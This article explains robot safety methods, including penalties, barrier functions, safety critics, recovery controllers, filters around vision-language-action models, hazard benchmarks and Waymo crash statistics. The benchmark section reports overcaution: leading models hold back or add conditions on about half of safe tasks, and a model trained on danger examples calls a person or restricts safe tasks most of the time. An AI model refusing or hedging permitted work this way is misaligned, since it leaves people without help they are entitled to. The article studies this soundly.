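Suppose a shortcut past the top of a staircase saves a robot time worth 10 points but has a 1% chance of causing a fall. If the penalty for a fall is 500 points, the shortcut gains 10 points and loses 5 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will take it. For the robot to avoid the shortcut, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points, or 10,000 if the chance of a fall were 0.1%.

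The robot also has to discover the risk. If it learns only by trial and error, its first fall will come on average after about 100 trips, and until then the penalty has no effect, however large it is. A penalty makes each failure count for more, but the failures still have to happen, either in a simulator or on the real stairs.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every penalty enormous. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for crossing a room. At first it falls on 20% of its attempts, and practice would eventually reduce this to 1%. If each fall carries a penalty of 1,000 points, an early attempt is worth 80 − 200 = −120 points on average. Standing still is worth 0, so training pushes the robot towards not moving, and it never gets the practice that would raise the average to 89.

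With a penalty of 100, the beginner's attempts would be worth 60 points, so it would keep practising, but it would also take the shortcut past the stairs. The same penalty can therefore be too small to prevent one danger and too large for learning a skill. This fits the results of Ossmy and colleagues, whose largest penalty worked poorly when they trained a simulated robot to walk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also needed a lot of effort to choose a fall penalty that reduced falls without holding back learning.

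A penalty also needs a damage signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to push a wooden block to a target. The arm lost 1 point for every tenth of a second until the block arrived. Without force or touch sensors, it sometimes learned to shove the block hard and let it slide, or to roll it.

The researchers then subtracted 0.2 points for every step in which the arm's sensor measured 50 newtons or more, and added 0.2 points for every step in which the fingertips touched the block. The arm still gains points by pressing too hard for four steps if this gets the block there one step sooner. A force of 49 newtons carries no penalty, though it could crush an egg.

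Lin and colleagues also limited the gripper's speed and made the controller adjust the arm's movement in response to the measured force. They tested each method in ten real runs, and any collision counted as a failure. Force sensing raised the success rate, but all the methods did much worse on the real arm than in simulation.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The bonus for touching the block can change which behaviour is best. A steady push that takes 12 steps loses 9.6 points, while a quick shove that takes 10 steps and touches the block for only one of them loses 9.8. This was useful because the researchers wanted steady pushing, but a bonus can also make a robot prefer behaviour its designers did not want.

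*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward at every step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

As in SPiDR's bound, γ reduces the weight of later steps. For simplicity, suppose γ is 1, the floor beside the stairs has a potential of −5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The robot loses 5 points when it steps next to the stairs and regains them when it moves away.

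Over a whole attempt, these gains and losses cancel. They add the same total to every route from the same starting point, so the best route stays the best. The same is true for other values of γ, as long as the potential is 0 when an attempt ends. A fall down the stairs therefore also returns the 5 points.

Shaping can still help because the robot receives a warning near the stairs, not only after a fall, so it may learn to keep away after fewer falls. But shaping doesn't change whether the shortcut past the stairs is worth taking. To make a fully trained robot more cautious, designers have to raise the penalty for harm or impose a constraint.

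### Barrier functions and braking

A *control barrier function* turns a constraint into a limit on the robot's next movement. It gives each state *x* a number *h*(*x*), which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The robot may only move in ways that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

The left side is how quickly *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The robot may approach a danger quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge of safety, it may not get any closer.

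Suppose *h* is the distance between a robot's hand and a glass, and α is 2 per second. The hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 50 cm away, and at up to 10 cm per second when it is 5 cm away. If the policy commands a faster approach, the software replaces the command with the most similar one that meets the condition, so the robot does not have to break a glass first.

Distance alone is not enough for a heavy robot on wheels, because it cannot stop at once. At speed *v*, with braking *a*, it needs a stopping distance of *v*²/2*a*. Engineers can therefore use

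*h* = distance to the edge − *v*²/2*a*

The table shows the robot's stopping distance on a dry floor, where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and on a wet floor, where it brakes at only 1.5.

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.08 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.33 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.33 m |

Suppose the engineers enter the braking figure for a dry floor, but somebody has just mopped it. A robot heading for a staircase at 2 metres per second may keep going until it is half a metre from the edge. It then brakes as hard as it can and still goes over at about 1.6 metres per second, because the braking figure was wrong even though the mathematics was correct.

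A test on the real robot can supply the right braking figure without a failure. Engineers wet the floor of an empty hall, drive the robot at 2 metres per second and measure how far it travels after it starts to brake. If it stops after 1.33 metres, it decelerates at 2²/(2 × 1.33), or about 1.5 metres per second squared. They should repeat the test, use the longest stopping distance and allow for delays. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the robot travels another 20 cm at this speed.

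The test covers only the floors the engineers try, and spilled cooking oil may be more slippery than water. The robot could brake gently whenever it enters a room, but this would show only that the floor has at least enough grip for gentle braking. Engineers who can't test every floor can assume poor grip everywhere and accept a slower robot. To stop within half a metre on the wet floor, it must travel no faster than about 1.2 metres per second.

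### Learned estimates of risk

For some dangers, nobody can write down a useful *h*. A network called a *safety critic* can instead learn to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained one in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, using a damage signal that is 1 when the robot fails and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary critic may underestimate the danger of an action for which it has little data. The researchers therefore trained theirs to overestimate danger. Training reduces the total

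½ × (prediction error)² + *w* × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the policy's actions)

where *w* sets how cautious the critic is. The first part keeps the estimates close to what the robot has experienced. The second part raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the records. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

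Before the robot acts, its policy proposes an action and the critic estimates the risk. If the risk is above a cut-off, the policy proposes another action, up to 100 times. If every proposal is too risky, the robot still takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the robots learned their tasks about as well or better.

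Some failures still occurred even when the researchers set the permitted chance of failure to zero. Like the learner that Castellano and colleagues studied, the critic starts with no information about danger and needs a few failures to learn it. In the researchers' tests, the average number of failures per attempt fell below the limit after about 500 attempts.

The method also limits the chance of failure on each attempt, not the total number of failures. The main experiments allowed a 3% chance, which permits about 30 failures in 1,000 attempts. In the researchers' theory, tightening the limit over time in a particular way makes failures rarer but doesn't rule out more of them. The total can still grow as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps allow about ten times as many failures.

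Engineers can train the critic on data from elsewhere, including simulated failures, before the real robot starts, but this can make the critic too cautious. Yang and colleagues tried an earlier method whose critic had learned from a simulated policy that failed as often as possible. When a real robot began learning to walk with its feet close together, it did not fall, but a recovery controller was in charge for 75.6% of the steps, so the robot had little chance to practise its own policy.

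### Taking over before a fall

Yang and colleagues at Google used knowledge of the robot's physics to decide when it needed help. Their method uses a *learner*, which tries to improve at a task, and a *recovery controller*, which only keeps the robot steady. The real robot was a 12.7 kg Unitree A1.

The recovery controller takes over if the robot tilts by more than about 15 degrees, if its body is too high or too low, or if it moves or rolls sideways too fast. In simulation, it returns control to the learner when a simple physics model predicts that the robot will stay within these limits for the next 0.16 seconds. The real robot had too little computing power to make this prediction, so the recovery controller took over for a fixed period of one second.

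The learner loses 1 point for each step under the recovery controller, so it can learn from near misses, which are much more frequent than falls and do no damage. The table shows the results on the real robot. The count of four falls comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), but the paper reports only that there were fewer than five.

| Skill | Training time | Falls | Steps under the recovery controller at first |
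|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% |

The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy and to place its feet 41% closer together. The recovery controller took over less often as the robot learned, though for two-leg balance it was still in charge for 67.5% of steps at the end. The robot went 45 minutes without falling, which is encouraging, but a robot that falls once every 15 minutes on average would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

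The robot also started with a lot built in. An existing controller calculated the force for each motor, and the learner adjusted only settings such as step frequency and foot placement. The researchers had tuned the recovery controller and pretrained the policy for two-leg balance in simulation. While the real robot moved at random, they also adjusted the limits at which the recovery controller takes over, and the fall counts seem to leave out this stage.

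Falls never reached zero in simulation. A larger robot learning to walk with its feet close together fell 335 times in 13,600 attempts, or about 2.5%. When the recovery controller looked twice as far ahead before handing back control, there were 204 falls. Limits that prevent more falls can also prevent movements the robot has to learn. With stricter limits on sideways movement, there were 275 falls, but the robot's reward dropped by more than half.

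### A teacher based on physics

A recovery controller can also show the learner how to get out of danger. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) paired a learner with a physics-based teacher that, unlike a human mentor, is fast enough to step in during a stumble. The engineers set outer limits the robot must never exceed and tighter inner limits for the learner. If the outer limit on tilt were 20 degrees, for example, the inner one might be 12. The gap allows for delays in the sensors and motors.

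When the robot reaches an inner limit, the teacher updates its physics model from the latest sensor readings and calculates how to bring the robot back. The learner later trains on recordings of these rescues as well as on its own actions. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more rescues the training includes. Ordinary training includes few such situations because they are rare.

A policy trained in simulation with varied friction and delays broke the safety limits on a real four-legged robot, while the robot with the teacher stayed within them. After 20 training runs of 15 seconds, Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off, and the learner kept the robot safe by itself for one 15-second run. This is a good sign that the learner had learned from the rescues, but one short run is little evidence of how often it would fail.

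In a simulated test over rough and icy ground, the robot completed the course with the teacher alone in 55.5 seconds, without a fall or collision. Adding the learner cut the time to 45.3 seconds, again without a fall or collision. The teacher was therefore enough to keep the robot safe in this test.

The proof that the teacher keeps the robot safe assumes that the teacher's physics model differs from the real robot by less than a known amount, which is the same weakness the braking figure has. The researchers added a program that estimates this difference while the robot moves and tries to correct for it. They also kicked and pushed the robot and dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back. The robot stayed within its limits, although the learner had not experienced any of these before.

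### Filters around vision-language-action models

A filter does not depend on how a policy works, so engineers can put one around a large vision-language-action model without retraining it. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, did this in simulation with π0.5. They fitted an ellipsoid around each object and another around the gripper, then used a barrier function to keep the gripper away from everything except the object it was meant to handle.

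To find that object, the filter uses a signal from inside the model. One small part of the network reliably responds most strongly to the part of the image containing the object the robot is about to approach. The filter reads this signal at every step and treats all the other objects it tracks as obstacles. If the signal is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

The researchers compared this with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, averaged over their four sets of tasks.

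| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The fixed filter did slightly better than the updated one with stationary obstacles because it had perfect information. Once the obstacles moved, it was almost useless. The updated filter still allowed a collision in more than a quarter of runs. It protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit things, and errors in locating objects also cause collisions.

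*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects more of the arm, with five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm. At the start of a task, a model that handles images and text identifies the hazard, and other software locates it with a depth camera and then tracks it. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 66% of runs to 27%. The robot completed its task without a collision in 50% of runs, up from 29%.

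A real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in 90 such experiments. But with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%.

Agarwal explains that the mathematical guarantee does not cover the working system, because it requires a hazard that stays still, exact measurements and a safe command that the robot can always carry out. The real filter updates the hazard's position only about every quarter of a second. In that time, a hazard moving at 5 cm per second, as in the simulated tests, travels just over 1 cm, but a person's hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 cm. The tracker also assumes that the hazard stays at the same height, so its position estimate could be wrong for a glass that somebody picks up.

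When it finds no safe command, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, while Agarwal's lets the original command through. Stopping is usually better for an arm on a table, but a walking robot that stops mid-step may fall.

Most of these models plan several actions at a time. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts a whole group of actions at once, because correcting each action separately suits such models poorly. In one example on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle and completed its task.

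### The case for design, and who names the hazard

Designed limits can work the first time a robot meets a danger, so nobody has to be hurt first. A filter with the right braking figure keeps a robot off the stairs on its first day. Further training can make a policy worse, as it did when As and colleagues continued training simulation-trained robots on real hardware, but the filter stays in place.

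But penalties, constraints and shields work only if someone has named the hazard in advance and the robot can sense it. A barrier around a glass on the table doesn't protect a glass on the floor that nobody listed, and no barrier helps if the camera can't see a glass door.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by specifying the harm instead of its causes. Yang and colleagues' robot doesn't need a list of hazards such as toys, wet patches and door sills, because its recovery controller responds to tilt whatever the cause. This works well for falls because the robot can measure the state of its own body. Responding to tilt does not help when a drawer closes on a child's fingers, which may not affect the robot's balance.

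Another answer is to let software do the naming, as both 2026 filters do. Treating everything except the target as an obstacle covers objects no engineer thought of, as long as the software detects them. But the target may be dangerous. A filter that lets a robot touch a pan so that it can move the pan will not stop it from spilling hot oil. Agarwal likewise limits the method to objects the robot should leave alone.

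Distance is the wrong measure for harms such as spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) examines filters that learn from images what is unsafe. One filter prevented a robot from spilling a bag's contents, but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

The paper attributes part of the problem to networks that only label a scene as safe or unsafe. Such a label hardly changes until the last moment, so the filter can't use it to determine which of two actions brings the robot closer to a spill. A score that falls gradually as the bag tips gives the filter more information. Training the network to produce this score still requires examples of bags tipping or spilling, though these could come from a simulator or from bags filled with dry rice.

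Engineers can also reduce the harm from hazards that nobody has named by limiting speed and force everywhere. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules of energy at 1 metre per second, but only 0.025 joules at 0.1 metres per second. The slower arm will do much less damage to whatever it hits, whether or not the camera saw it, but it takes ten times as long to cover the same distance. It can also still scald somebody by pouring boiling water on them, because that harm doesn't depend on the arm's speed.

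## What models know about danger from text and video

Sergey Levine uses a slippery-floor sign to illustrate a danger that a machine can foresee by common sense, without an accident. He told Patel that no self-driving car in 2009 could have predicted what happens to someone who walks past the sign, and that even five years before the interview, researchers had basically no idea how to build a machine that could. He did not claim that today's models act like experts, and he also expects robots to learn from their mistakes.

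### Asking a model what could go wrong

The simplest way to use this knowledge is to give a picture from the robot's camera to a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images and text together, and ask what could go wrong with the next step. Suppose the robot is about to put a full glass beside a laptop. The model's training text includes many accounts of spilled drinks and ruined computers, so it can warn of a spill and suggest another table without anyone having written a rule about glasses and laptops.

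Engineers can also give such a model general rules in ordinary language. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because "they are in English". Language models can now interpret English rules, so the paper proposes *robot constitutions*, lists of such rules that software can generate, amend and adapt to a particular environment.

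### Predicting the result of each action

With a world model, a planner can instead compare the likely results of several actions. Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from behind a wineglass. Reaching straight for it takes 2 seconds and has a predicted 30% chance of knocking the wineglass over. Reaching around takes 3 seconds and has a predicted 1% chance. If the planner assigns 1 penalty point for each second and 100 for a broken glass, the expected penalty is 2 + 30 = 32 points for the straight reach and 3 + 1 = 4 for the longer one. The robot therefore reaches around, even though it has never broken a glass.

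In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun called the cost of harm a *guardrail objective*. His planner applies it to every predicted step, while the task cost applies only to the final result. The planner can therefore reject a plan that gets the mug into the robot's hand but breaks the wineglass on the way. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says go directly from a situation to an action and cannot predict the action's effects.

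Some earlier robots planned in a similar way, using simulations that engineers had written by hand. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes a small robot that had to get through a narrow corridor full of other robots, which stood in for pedestrians staring at their phones. About twice a second, it simulated roughly ten possible moves, including how the other robots would react to it and to each other. It marked a move as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 cm. The paper compares the robot to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Popperian creatures, which discard bad actions in imagination instead of having to try them and survive, as Skinnerian creatures do. But the robot had unusually good information about its surroundings, because a motion capture system supplied the position of every other robot.

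LeCun's world model would learn largely from video, but predicting every pixel works poorly because uncertainty about the future blurs the predictions. If a glass on the edge of a table could roll left or right, a network that minimises its average error may predict a faint glass on both sides. His alternative, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA, converts video into a compact description and predicts how that description will change. Meta AI gives the example of a driver who has to anticipate nearby cars but not the position of each leaf. An extra input lets the network predict several possible futures, so a driver can slow down in case another car does not stop at a junction.

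Ignoring details could also hide a danger, because training may lead a JEPA to drop information that is hard to predict. A thin film of water on tiles barely changes the image, and video gives few clues to whether a particular foot will slip on it, so the compact description might leave the water out.

The best-known of these models, V-JEPA 2, learned from a million hours of video, about 60 times the number of hours LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun cites research that found some grasp of intuitive physics in this family of models, and he presented V-JEPA 2 and other learned world models as planners for robots. In his diagram of one of them, DINO-WM, the planner scores a plan only by how close its predicted end state is to the target. That tests whether a robot can reach a goal, but gives little evidence on whether it would reject a dangerous way of getting there. LeCun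 has an interest in the success of such models because his company, AMI Labs, is developing them.

### From naming a hazard to a workable response

Researchers have tested vision-language models on danger more thoroughly than world models. The newest of these tests, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. A model had to decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. For the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person.

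A model that chose correctly then had to identify the risk and finally describe a workable next step. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the two leading models were still right after each stage.

| Stage | Claude Opus 5.5, single images | GPT-6 Astra, single images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kind of response | 72.6% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
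| Also the right risk | 69.6% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Also a workable next step | 56.1% | 55.8% | 61.5% | 57.2% |

Models lost most of their points by choosing the wrong kind of response, and few answers failed because the model misunderstood the risk. On single images, proposing a next step that would not work lowered scores by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. Human experts are better at choosing the kind of response. When three of them labelled 320 tasks without seeing the answers, their majority vote matched the official response in 92% to 94% of cases.

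The leading models erred mostly on the side of caution. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly went ahead in 4.6% of the tasks that called for refusal, a question or precautions, but it held back or added conditions in 49.2% of safe tasks. A household robot with the same habits would cause few accidents through recklessness, but it would often hesitate over safe chores.

More training on danger can make a model more overcautious, even as its scores improve. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, which raised its final score from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. However, the trained model called a person in 55.6% of the sequences where the robot could have recovered alone, up from 7.1% before training. It also restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks in the sequences.

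Some correct answers depended little on the images. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-image tasks completely right from the wording of the request alone, compared with 50.3% when it also had the image. A model can guess that a request to carry a knife calls for precautions without noticing which way the blade points. On sequences, it scored 22.2% from the wording alone and 57.4% with the full input. Its score fell to 44.4% when the earlier images were in the wrong order, so it was using the order of events in those tasks.

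The marking was also fairly lenient. When a task called for precautions, an answer could pass by covering half of those on the official list. If the listed precautions for carrying a hot pan were to use an oven glove and to keep the pan away from a child, an answer that mentioned only the glove could pass.

### Earlier tests of the same knowledge

Google DeepMind's second ASIMOV benchmark tested separately whether models could recognise a danger and whether they could predict how an action would affect it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based its scenarios on hospital reports of injuries. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model had to choose the most likely injury from four options, then judge whether telling the grandmother would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or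 make no difference.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best models correctly predicted the effect of an action only 74% of the time, and the severity of the injury afterwards 66% of the time. A planner needs both predictions to compare actions. All three models have since been replaced, so the gap between naming injuries and predicting the effects of actions matters more than the scores.

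Scores also fell when the models had to watch an accident develop. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points worse at recognising risks in video than in written scenarios, and GPT-5 was 40 points worse. The models also had to give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Smaller and faster models, which suit a robot's on-board computer better, generally scored lower.

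*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions in video, using dangers drawn from hospital records and a language model's survey of the home. It covers six areas, from the bedroom to the balcony, but not the kitchen, where a robot would encounter most knives and hot pans. General models also seem to lack the specialist knowledge needed in scientific laboratories. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) reports that their safety performance on the LABSHIELD benchmark dropped by 32% on average in high-risk scenes such as handling chemicals.

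*EARBench* (2024) tests whole plans. Models write safety guidelines, invent a risky scene, plan a task in it and assess the plan. The benchmark scores risk and effectiveness separately, so a model cannot do well just by planning to do nothing. But because models write the guidelines, the test may leave out hazards they do not know about. Hospital records reduce this problem because they contain real accidents, including ones a model might not think of.

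### Moving safely

None of these tests required a robot to move. A model can describe a safe way to carry a pan, but the policy that controls the robot's arm may still hit somebody with it. GR00T caused damage in most of its successful runs on simulated household tasks, even though it was pretrained on images and text.

A robot that correctly recognises a danger may still fail to prevent an accident if it acts at the wrong time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model finds the moment when something important happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, that error leaves the cup with 48 millilitres too much or too little. The model can also stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near and let it resume once the area is clear. The timing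 can be less precise in this case because the robot can stop while the person is still several steps away.

Google has since released Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company says the model increased the share of tasks completed safely by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The article gives no starting figures. A relative increase of 43% could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%, and only a robot at 93% would be of much use in a home.

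A robot also has to see a hazard before it can apply what it knows. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that in tests by the firm Robocurve, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images. Robocurve deliberately gave the robots dangerous instructions, so these figures do not estimate how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary use.

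### Testing robots in generated video

Engineers can use a video model to test how a robot would act in situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child's hand under its gripper. The robot's policy receives a generated camera image and chooses an action, the video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the cycle repeats. Engineers don't have to write equations for cloth or water, because the video model has learned from recordings how they usually move.

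*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested robot policies in generated video. The team adapted the company's video model, Veo, to follow a two-armed robot's commands and keep its several camera views consistent. They used image-editing software to add unfamiliar objects to pictures of real scenes, then used the edited pictures to look for unsafe behaviour without staging it in the real world. They checked the system against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's policy on five tasks, and it predicted well which versions would do better.

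Ranking policies correctly is easier than predicting how often each one fails. If generated video predicts success rates of 30% and 50% for two policies whose real rates are 60% and 80%, the ranking is right but both predictions are 30 points too low. Engineers can use the ranking to choose the better policy. To decide whether it is safe enough for a home, they need to know how often it fails, and for rare accidents they would need a very accurate estimate.

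Generated scenes can also break the laws of physics. Jindal and colleagues made their benchmark videos with Veo 3 and had to discard some for this reason. People can notice that a falling cup has passed through a table, but an automatic test might record that the cup landed safely. Subtler errors are more worrying. A video in which a wineglass survives a hard grip may look natural because force is invisible. A dangerous action in generated video is therefore a good reason to investigate a policy, but the absence of dangerous actions is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe.

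LeCun goes further and argues that a world model should not generate video, because it should predict only what matters for the decision. This objection applies more to a robot that must plan every second than to engineers who test a policy overnight. DeepMind has continued to use generated environments. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model created thousands of simulations from real camera data to help train the new robot model.

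### Forces, weights and the robot's own limits

The main objection to relying on text and video is that they leave out much of what a robot needs to know about its own actions. Video does not show whether a closed suitcase is full or how hard someone gripped a jar to open it, and human hands differ from a robot's gripper anyway. The monkeys that learned to fear snakes from edited video only had to learn what to avoid, whereas a robot has to handle many of the things that could go wrong.

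The ASIMOV benchmark supports this objection. Jindal and colleagues told models the limits of an imaginary robot, for example that each arm could carry 10 kg and that anything between 10 and 20 kg needed both arms. The models had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. The best model broke the stated limits in 38.6% of cases, and the worst in 75%. Many errors involved the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, the gripper was a simple clamp that could not hold an object whose weight would make it rotate, and all the major models chose an unsafe place to grip.

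The models failed even though they had the limits in writing. They still had to connect those numbers to what was in the picture, such as by estimating an object's weight or where it would balance. Jindal and colleagues improved performance on this with only 200 training examples, which demonstrated listing the objects in a picture, checking each one against the limit and then answering. After further training that penalised violations, their model broke the limits less often than any of the major models. The examples were generated images with human labels, so the improvement required no real failure or experience. The model apparently already had a good deal of information about the objects and had to be trained to use it.

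A picture can't show what is inside a closed suitcase. A common reply is that a little real experience can fill such gaps. A robot that knows from general knowledge that the suitcase may be heavy could pull gently upwards with one arm and stop if the force reached 98 newtons, the weight of 10 kg. If the suitcase was still on the floor, the robot would know that it needed both arms, without having dropped anything or strained a motor.

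Some evidence suggests that robots need little experience to adapt to a new body. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different. Those examples taught the model to perform tasks with the new arms, but this is not evidence that it also learned how much force the arms can take or how hard they can press on a cup before it breaks.

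Text can also include measurements of force. ISO/TS 15066, an industrial standard that Jindal and colleagues consulted, gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. A robot can follow such a limit without hurting anyone to discover it, if it can measure its own force accurately.

### Other people's accidents

A robot that foresees danger in this way avoids accidents of its own, but its knowledge still comes partly from accidents that happened to people. One recorded accident can inform every robot that uses the model. The reports behind the ASIMOV benchmark come from about 100 American hospitals, which together record some 500,000 injuries a year. If a robot warns a grandmother about her pills, it is drawing on reports of children who swallowed similar ones.

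These records cover some dangers much better than others. A hospital records the child who swallowed a pill, but not the many children whose parents took it away in time, and it has no reason to record a broken plate or a burnt-out motor. The records also describe accidents involving people's own actions and bodies. A person does not keep closing a hand on somebody's finger because a force sensor has failed, but a robot might, and records of human accidents are little help in estimating how often. Jindal and colleagues do not want to wait for reports of accidents caused by AI to fill this gap, because such reports are scarce and each could mean someone has been hurt.

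## Records of machines in service

Reports of accidents caused by machines are scarce, except for those involving driverless taxis. In the United States, driverless taxi operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The operators use simulation alongside real driving, so the records show which mistakes the cars still made on the road. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

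### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, the cars would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they were in about three. Because three is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high. Even then, it would be about 85% below the human rate.

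The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A careful driver has less control over being hit from behind, but the published totals do not separate those crashes from ones in which the Waymo hit the car in front.

Waymo calculates the human rates from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

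The comparison also has to count the same thing for Waymo and for human drivers, and Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

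The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles to see how much newer cars matter. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

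Quartz (2026) reports that analysts criticize Waymo's cars for using only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and the five areas have little snow. Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to a human driver, so there is no control group. The cars can also request help from a remote employee in unusual situations, so the record covers software and staff together.

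### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates reliably in the areas where it operates, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

If a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

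In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's fleet was less than 4 million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026. It drives over 4 million miles a week, so it probably reached 275 million within days.

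Reaching the distance passes the test only if the fleet has had no deaths, and Waymo's main figures do not list deaths separately. With one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 580 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and country roads.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have about a 55% chance.

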